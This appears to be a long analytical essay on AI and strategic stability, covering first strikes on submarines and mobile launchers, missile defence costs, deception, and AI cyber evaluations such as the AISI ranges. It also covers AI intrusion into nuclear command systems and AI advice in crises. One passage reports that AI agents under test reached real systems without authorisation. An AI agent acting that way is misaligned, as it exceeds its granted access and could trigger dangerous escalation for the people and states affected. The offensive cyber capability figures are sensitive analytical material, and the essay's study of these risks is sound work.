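The twelve planned Columbia-class submarines will have 16 missile tubes each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Columbia Submarine Fleet Production Should Be Radically Expanded*. Suppose all twelve are at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of destroying all twelve is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 per cent. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all twelve rises to about 89 per cent.

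| Hidden targets | 95% chance for each | 99% for each | 99.9% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Even a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to detect, identify, track and hit it. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying a given submarine is 81 per cent, and the chance of destroying all twelve is under 9 per cent.

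Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose all twelve strikes rely on one data link that fails 5 per cent of the time, and everything else works perfectly. The attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given submarine, and now has the same chance of destroying all twelve. The other 5 per cent of the time, all twelve survive. If failures were independent, the most likely bad result would be a single survivor, and three or more submarines would survive only about 2 per cent of the time.

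Shared failures therefore make complete success more likely, but they also create a real chance of complete failure. That is especially dangerous for an attacker relying on missile defence to stop missiles from the surviving submarines, because a defence that could handle one submarine might be useless against twelve. Shared failures also limit what better sensors can achieve. If the data link fails 5 per cent of the time, improvements elsewhere cannot raise the chance of complete success above 95 per cent.

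The attacker would also struggle to estimate how likely a shared failure is. It can practise following one submarine, but as Winter-Levy points out, it cannot test an attack on all of them. Twelve successful exercises against the same kind of submarine might all have depended on something the enemy would change in wartime. The strikes have to be nearly simultaneous, because the first explosion may warn the remaining crews.

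An attack on silos faces a different time limit, because their owner may launch the missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. Pimpale proposes firing from submarines close to the enemy's coast, on low, fast trajectories that reach inland targets in under 10 minutes. He estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He roughly guesses that killing them might add a delay of about 10 minutes, but it would also remove the people who could surrender. This part of the plan depends least on AI, since the missiles use well-understood technology.

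Pimpale thinks better guidance could make such an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. Missiles that typically miss by 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo with a 5-kiloton warhead. He estimates that 0.3 kilotons would be enough if they missed by only 10 to 15 metres. Civilian deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands. But small warheads work only against targets whose positions the attacker knows to within metres. The attacker would still need large warheads for barrages against moving launchers and depth charges against submarines.

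### Intercepting the survivors

The attacker's missile defences determine how many enemy missiles a first strike can afford to miss. Pimpale and his critics agree that existing systems could not stop the missiles of even one surviving submarine. By Pimpale's figures, one submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if the shots are independent, but uses up the supply after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is 63 per cent.

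Firing missiles has also been cheaper than stopping them. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. Pimpale expects AI to reverse this ratio by automating engineering and administration, and predicts that the cost of military hardware could fall by a factor of ten.

Pimpale's evidence suggests a smaller saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies he examines, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Removing both entirely would cut costs by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove at least two-thirds of the remaining costs, which include materials, parts and factory labour. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too, because much of their price pays for design and testing. He acknowledges that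 mass production depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and that AI may be slow to acquire it.

One proposal would place 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads and decoys. If each interceptor weighs 1,000 kg and costs 100,000 dollars to build, and launch prices fall to 100 dollars per kg, the total is 20 billion dollars. At the proposal's figure for the current launch price, 1,600 dollars per kg, launch alone would cost 160 billion. Building the interceptors would add 100 billion if each cost about a million dollars, roughly what officials estimated in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. The United States could afford the combined 260 billion over several years.

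A concentrated salvo is a more serious problem, because interceptors on the far side of the Earth can't reach it. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors must be in orbit for one to be in the right place, so stopping ten missiles fired together would take 100,000. Stopping all 16 missiles from a submarine would take 160,000. At his prices, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the defence 2 billion dollars, far more than the missile itself costs, so the orbital part of his plan still leaves defence more expensive than attack.

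*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses a lower figure of 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, and more for missiles whose engines burn for less time. Even 1,600 interceptors would cost 320 million dollars at Pimpale's prices.

Ground-launched interceptors are more promising. Pimpale thinks that AI could reduce their cost from $70 million to about $3 million and that each could carry dozens of small kill vehicles, which steer themselves into separate warheads. They would have to distinguish warheads from decoys in space, where light and heavy objects follow the same path. He suggests using laser pulses, which would push a light decoy off course but barely move a warhead.

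Winter-Levy expects decoys to remain cheaper than interceptors. A classifier that tells decoys from warheads would also need data from enemy missile tests, which the enemy can withhold or falsify. He cites an estimate that an American system could cost 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years and might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in by truck.

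### Deception

Edward Geist of RAND has developed the broadest argument against AI-enabled detection, which is that AI will help deception more than detection. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), published in War on the Rocks, argues that technologies of misdirection are winning. Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to plan deception automatically, using "fog of war machines", which RAND's study of future warfare also describes.

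An AI system that detects fakes needs examples of real launchers and signals, and the state hiding its forces controls most of them. That state can give its decoys the heat and radio signals of real launchers. It can also add flaws typical of fakes to its genuine radio traffic so that real signals look false. More data does not help when the enemy has shaped it. Lin (2025), in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, reviewed Geist's 2023 book on the subject under the heading "More Data Is Not the Answer". Karadeniz (2025), in another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, summarises Geist's view that the problem of reasoning under uncertainty makes total awareness unattainable.

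Lalwani argues against the idea that a first strike could be certain to succeed. To be sure it had found every weapon, the attacker would have to be sure it had seen through every countermeasure, including those it had never encountered. She asks whether a president would really trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

The argument has limits. A physical decoy has to fool radar, cameras and heat sensors at once, and it needs a crew that drives it as a real crew would. Pimpale points out that a large fleet of such decoys would take people and money away from the real force. Deception is also hard to maintain because it has to work every day, since the attacker can choose when to strike. It is hardest against a sensor that the defender doesn't know about, because the defender can't design a decoy to fool it. An attacker with good missile defence might also accept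 missing a few weapons, since it could try to intercept them after launch.

Geist's argument best supports the claim that deception can deny an attacker certainty, which a cautious attacker would want before striking. It is less reassuring for the defender, who cannot tell whether the deception is working. A state with 100 launchers and 900 decoys might be safe and still believe it was vulnerable.

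### Which side adapts first

Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need at least a year for new satellites, two to four years for a system that tracks submarines, and three to five years for missile defence. The defender would need only months to cover its roads, but at least five to seven years to build new submarines. He concludes that a state with a sufficient lead could break out in two to five years, because it would answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next.

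But the attacker needs every part of this system to work at once, so the defender may only have to counter one. If better sensors threatened its submarines, the defender could disperse its launchers, change patrol routes or add warheads long before it could build a new submarine. Meanwhile, the attacker would still be building its missile defence. Pimpale acknowledges that the attacker's AI would also have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

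Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state processes the intelligence it already collects. Such an improvement could create a dangerous period, especially if AI progress were very fast. Thousands of new satellites or millions of underwater sensors would be much harder to miss. Pimpale suggests hiding radar functions in a commercial network such as Starlink but doubts that they would stay secret.

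The gains that are easiest to hide are therefore in software, and for submarines these currently look incremental. Larger gains depend on new hardware, which would give the rival time to respond. An exception would be a state that already had excellent sensors and lacked only the ability to interpret their data, which is more plausible for finding launchers than submarines.

The history of submarine tracking shows that defenders do not always respond promptly. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Green suggesting that the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s. Winter-Levy still thinks the odds favour the defender, but he and Lalwani accept that this could change if an AI system went quickly from below human ability to far above it.

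### Good enough to attack, or to frighten

A cautious state would not attack with a 54 per cent chance of destroying all twelve of its rival's submarines, because it would face a 46 per cent chance of retaliation. But the rival, if attacked, would have a better-than-even chance of losing them all. A system can therefore be far too unreliable to justify an attack and still give the rival reason to fear one.

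Even before modern AI, neither the United States nor China could be completely confident about whether China's mobile missiles would survive an attack. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American radar network could follow China's DF-31 launchers. He doubted that it could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but he also found that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

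Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that can reliably locate launchers or submarines could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate and increase the incentive to strike first. Pimpale makes a similar point about unfinished systems. A state that expects them to work has reason to expand its arsenal or prepare to launch sooner. This is the best-supported part of his case because it requires only that leaders find the danger plausible.

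Whether a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces is good enough to use is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Supporters of assured destruction hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who believed war was unavoidable might therefore accept an imperfect strike to reduce the losses.

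The size of the rival's arsenal matters. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could adapt. The essay describes Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal but little AI, as a less certain case, and smaller nuclear powers as much more vulnerable.

Suppose the United States destroys 90 per cent of a rival's missiles, and each surviving missile carries one warhead and no decoys. A rival that started with 300 missiles has 30 left. If the United States divided its 44 existing interceptors among them as evenly as possible, about ten missiles would get through. A rival that started with 30 missiles has three left, and the United States could fire 14 interceptors at each. It would almost certainly stop all three unless a shared fault made all the interceptors fail.

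## Cyber attack and defence

A cyber operation needs no new satellites or interceptors, so an attacker can use better software almost as soon as it exists. Evaluators have measured very fast AI gains in this field. If a lead in one domain can upset relations between states, it should do so here before it does at sea or in space.

### The stages of an operation

An attacker first finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a careless setting, and uses it to get in. The attacker then moves through the network to the target computers and causes harm there, such as theft, disruption or physical damage.

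Expert labour limits some stages of an attack more than others. Entry may take little skill if somebody has leaked a password. Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software takes a specialist, and moving through an unfamiliar network requires a long series of decisions, any of which may expose the intruder. The difficulty of the last stage depends on the target. Copying files is easy once an intruder has reached them, but wrecking a power station requires someone who knows how its machinery fails.

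In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect most organisations. These attackers concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents can cheaply examine the old programs and forgotten websites of organisations that no expert would have bothered with.

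### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to measure how well a model can carry out a long attack alone. The range imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

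Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, although AISI later gave the figure as 3. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between the two Mythos Preview versions.

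The range had no active defenders and lacked much of the protective software that a real company might use. The models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI announced on 1 December that two such models had solved it.

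| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so its failure suggests that Zero Energy was much harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost $168,000, roughly what one senior specialist might earn in a year.

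The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The error weakens the result, but it also illustrates how hard it is to defend a network, since specialists had built this one to be secure and still left a mistake in it.

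Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The model might have done better with a larger budget or human guidance.

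### The rate of progress

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimated doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, revised to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

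The February estimate changes little when any one model is left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they cannot be used to measure how much further its abilities extend. AISI also limited how much computing each attempt could use. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

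On OpenAI's own scale for cyber risk, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can do either of the following without human help: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as Critical, the first model to receive that label.

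The label is a company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's later test supports part of it. Both Astra models devised their own attacks on a hardened network after receiving only an objective. However, the network was simulated, and the models started inside it. There is therefore strong evidence that AI can do expert work in cyber operations, but none yet that it can beat expert defenders.

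### Who received the strongest models

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was too powerful for general release and announced it together with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals (ITPro, *AI is getting better at security*).

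OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to vetted organisations through a programme called Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. It planned to open the model to ordinary customers soon afterwards, but with limits on its strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model can find flaws, confirm that an attacker could exploit them, and develop repairs.

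Defenders have used such models mainly to search their own systems. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, AISI tested whether models could find unsafe settings in its cloud research platform. AISI also says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws.

When an AI model finds a software flaw, users are protected only after someone writes a fix and they install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix exposed flaws within hours instead of days, but many systems fall far short of that standard. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French businesses, most of them supermarkets. The company behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

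### How long a lead lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. They are most likely to find one among open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

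If users install half of all outstanding repairs every two months, a quarter of the systems are still vulnerable after four months and about 9 per cent after seven. This assumes that the repairs are ready on the first day, but finding the flaws and writing the repairs would take up some of the time.

A model can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in ability grows. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks 55 to 71 per cent as long as the leader can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the range falls to 36 to 55 per cent. AISI made its comparison with models released before the large jump in April, and warns that open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule. Haigh, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects open models comparable to Astra on cyber tasks during 2027.

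The lag between public models is only a rough guide to one state's lead over another, because states may have secret models, steal models or be slow to adopt them. An intruder who enters a network during the lead may stay there after the lead ends. That gives the leading state a reason to break into many systems quickly, including systems it has no immediate wish to damage.

### Whether the balance between states has moved

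Much of the AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that its developer released in July. ARTEX directs an AI model that the user supplies. Microsoft found several Chinese and North Korean state groups using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Criminals adopted it too. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations.

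These attackers did not need the most advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI found they mostly used Chinese models, particularly cheap ones from DeepSeek. The NCSC thinks that such tools exploit leaked passwords and bad settings, not newly discovered flaws, according to the magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise says the tools let attackers work faster and at larger scale without changing their techniques.

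Attacking many targets can be worthwhile even when most attempts fail. iAfrica cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that one Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine. A team with only enough experts for ten careful attacks would need nine to succeed to match that.

Cyberattacks have also disrupted governments. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November and restored the service three days later. Another attack forced some British welfare services offline. None of these disruptions visibly changed what a state could achieve by force, though espionage could still do lasting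 harm that outsiders cannot see.

So far, AI seems to have made attacks more common for everyone without giving any one state a decisive advantage. The tools spread to several states and to criminals within months. A shortage of hackers may not have been what limited states' use of cyber attacks. The French refrigerator attack spoiled large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires, but it was apparently easy, and whoever ordered it needed the will to attack French shops more than exceptional skill.

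The balance could still shift if one state repaired its systems much faster than another. Even if two states had equally good attack software, one that still depended on thousands of old, privately owned control systems would be more vulnerable than one that had replaced them.

### Attackers against defenders

An attacker can choose the time and place and needs only one usable route, while the defender has to protect every route. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws. The defender has a 90 per cent chance of finding and repairing each one, and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, each flaw has a 1 per cent chance of being both unrepaired and known to the attacker, and the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one such flaw to use. If the defender's chance of repairing each flaw rises to 99 per cent, the attacker's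 chance falls to just under 10 per cent.

The attacker's and defender's searches for flaws may not be independent, which helps the defender. Two sides that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who runs it first can remove most of what the attacker would find. The defender also owns the code and its documentation and can test the system openly for as long as necessary. An attacker often sees only the outside of the system and has to avoid attracting attention.

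An attacker may need only one flaw to get into a system, but most operations require further steps after that. If an intruder has to take ten more steps and each carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the chance of finishing unnoticed is about 35 per cent. Many current AI tools run a higher risk of detection because they work fast and generate conspicuous activity.

Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. The FBI reports that some intruders using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An organisation could let software isolate computers automatically, but a false alarm might then stop a hospital or a factory.

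Attackers may have the advantage during the transition, and defenders later. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days after a program's release to find a certain kind of flaw, and the defender needed 30 days to find and repair it, so the defender was safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day while the defender still takes 30, the system is exposed for 29 days. If developers use AI to find and repair the flaw before release, the exposure disappears.

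This is also why RAND's study of future warfare favoured defenders in the long run. That outcome depends on developers checking new code at least as fast as they write it, and AI is helping them write more. Better code would not stop people from leaking passwords or choosing bad settings. Old equipment may also stay in service for decades after its maker stops repairing it, so the transition could take a very long time for some military and industrial systems.

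### Why cyber leads deter poorly

Better cyber defences can help a state deter by denial, and the state can often describe those defences without weakening them. Threatening to punish a rival with a cyber attack is harder because, as with the secret codebreaker in the first section, revealing the capability could make it useless. Proving that it can enter a particular power network, for example, would help the network's owner find and fix the flaw.

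AI could make it easier for a state to show that its threat of a cyber attack is credible. If a team needs six months to find a way into a rival's network, demonstrating it lets the rival close it, and six months' work is lost. If a model can find another in a day, the state loses little by revealing one as proof that it could find more. But the rival may have a similar model and use it to repair its systems after the warning. The threat would be credible only while the first state could find flaws faster than the rival could remove them, and neither side would know in advance how long that would last.

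Threats of punishment also work only if the victim knows whom to punish. France blamed Iran for the refrigerator attack about four weeks after it happened. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) lists the evidence French officials gave, which included digital infrastructure used by the hackers, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusation baseless. Similar attacks hit supermarkets in ten other European countries in November, and The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) reported later that month that nobody had blamed any group for them.

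Attackers can plant language traces or borrow another group's infrastructure, so clues to who carried out an attack are less reliable than they look. Shared AI tools make these clues even less reliable. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and software, but Chinese spies, North Korean hackers and South Korean criminals who all use ARTEX will leave some of the same traces. Security researchers have counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX. Canada did not name the attackers who entered its networks.

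Attribution is slow, but France's case suggests that it can succeed, because investigators could compare the attack with the same unit's earlier operations. A month's delay matters little for sanctions or arrest warrants, but far more if leaders have to decide within hours whether a rival has begun a war. Plausible deniability may also tempt a state to launch cyberattacks on targets it would not dare to bomb. In Arab News' *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran's shadow war*, the Iran specialist Clément Therme describes the spread to civilian targets in Europe as "horizontal escalation", a widening of the conflict.

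### Intrusion into nuclear command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warnings, decisions and launch orders. Some also serve conventional forces. For example, a satellite that detects missile launches can warn of both nuclear and conventional attacks. In a conventional war, an enemy would have a strong military reason to disable it, even if they did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

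Spying and preparing an attack look much the same from inside the network, because both involve finding a flaw, gaining entry and moving around. The victim may discover the intruder before any damage occurs and have to guess the intruder's purpose.

Suppose that during a crisis a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is planning a nuclear first strike. It believes that a rival with such a plan would break into a shared communications network 90 per cent of the time, and that a rival planning only a conventional war would do so 30 per cent of the time, to disrupt conventional forces. If the government then discovers an intrusion, the chance that a nuclear strike is coming rises to 25 per cent. This exceeds the 20 per cent threshold from the first section, at which a leader would strike first if doing so could destroy most of the enemy's weapons.

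If the network carried only nuclear orders, a rival planning a conventional war might break into it just 1 per cent of the time. An intrusion would then be much more alarming, raising the chance of a nuclear strike to 91 per cent. But a government that detected every intrusion would find one only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the shared network. Sharing therefore makes each intrusion weaker evidence of a nuclear attack but gives the government reason to fear one much more often.

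An intrusion can also do damage whatever its purpose. A government that loses a warning satellite or a communications link knows less about what its enemy is doing and may doubt that a later order to retaliate would get through. Those doubts give it a reason to act while its remaining systems still work.

AI could make such intrusions more common by letting a state search many military networks at once. AI agents could also intrude without being ordered to. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems without authorisation, including in what OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. If a state's agent entered an NC3 system in the same way, the victim would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

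The ranges do not show that current models could enter such systems. The most important nuclear links may be separate from the internet and run on unusual equipment, and specialists may be watching them. An attacker also could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. But an intrusion can be dangerous even if the rival keeps control of its weapons. If the rival finds unfamiliar software on one shared network, it cannot be sure there is none on the others.

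## AI advice and faster decisions in a crisis

A government that finds an intruder in its military networks may have only minutes to decide what the intrusion means. AI can sort the evidence and draft responses much faster than officials can, but a leader may then act on conclusions that nobody has had time to check.

### From the sensor to the leader

Suppose a satellite detects a hot plume rising over a rival's missile field. Software has to identify the plume as a missile, and analysts compare the report with radar and other intelligence. Advisers then tell the leader what the evidence probably means and how the country could respond.

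| Stage | Task | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Recognise a launch | Older software already does this, and machine learning could replace it |
| Analyst | Combine the warning with other intelligence | In use for conventional operations |
| Adviser | Judge the rival's intentions and draft options | Armed forces are testing AI planners, and governments are exploring wider uses |
| Leader | Decide whether to launch | Several nuclear powers have promised to keep this human |

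Public evidence about AI inside nuclear systems is thin, and Horowitz calls it nascent at best. But AI outside those systems can also affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI with no nuclear role may leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It adds that advice from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow may bias leaders towards acting.

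Whether AI gives a leader more or less time to decide depends on how the military uses the minutes it saves. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Confirming the warning takes 8 minutes, reaching the leader takes 5 and carrying out a launch order takes 7, so the leader has 10 minutes to think. If AI cuts confirmation to 3 minutes, the leader has 15. The gain disappears if the rival moves its missiles closer and they arrive 5 minutes sooner. It also shrinks if AI planners, which draft options in seconds, send the leader 30 options, because 15 minutes allows only 30 seconds for each. The leader would probably read only the top few, so the ranking would determine much of the decision.

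### Machines that launch and machines that advise

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the closest thing to an arsenal that launches itself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the country's leaders, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still made the final decision. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

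A system like this could make a crisis safer. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if an attack kills them have less need to launch based only on a warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need an automated version because newer missiles leave less time to respond. But such a system might malfunction, or someone might hack it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, consider a more aggressive use of AI, making nuclear threats believable. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car so that the other driver has to swerve.

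They tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while others read that humans would control the launch.

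In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that automating the threat made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, even though they did not, on average, find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, and that this uncertainty made some of them cautious.

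The effects are modest, and a hundred or so MPs is a small sample for measuring a nine-point difference. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that without showing them the code, and it would have a motive to bluff. The result still matters here because the threat doesn't require AI to outperform anyone. It works by removing human reluctance, which a simple rule-based program could do.

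The United States, Britain, France and China have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia has not. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 a valuable first step. These commitments cover the launch itself, so a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be keeping them.

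AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers worry so much about AI launching weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. In one Cold War example, the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. VRYAN controlled no weapons, but its biased results shaped what Soviet leaders believed and contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

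### The false alarm of September 1983

Six weeks before that exercise, on 26 September, a Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. The system used no machine learning, but a much better system would have the same problem.

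Suppose a system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In calm times, the chance of a real attack on a given day might be one in a million. Over a million days, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. The table shows how this percentage changes with the likelihood of an attack and with a system that raises a hundred times fewer false alarms.

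| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is genuine, if false alarms occur on 1 day in 10,000 | Alarm is genuine, if false alarms occur on 1 day in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.99% |

On a calm day, even the better system's alarm is no more likely to be genuine than false. In a severe crisis, an alarm from either system looks almost certain to be genuine, though neither has become more accurate. The table also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, which is doubtful because exercises, jamming and unusual troop movements would produce signals the system had rarely seen. If false alarms rose to one day in 100, an alarm on the most dangerous day would be genuine only half the time. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, since there is no large set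 of real ones, and this makes hidden flaws more likely.

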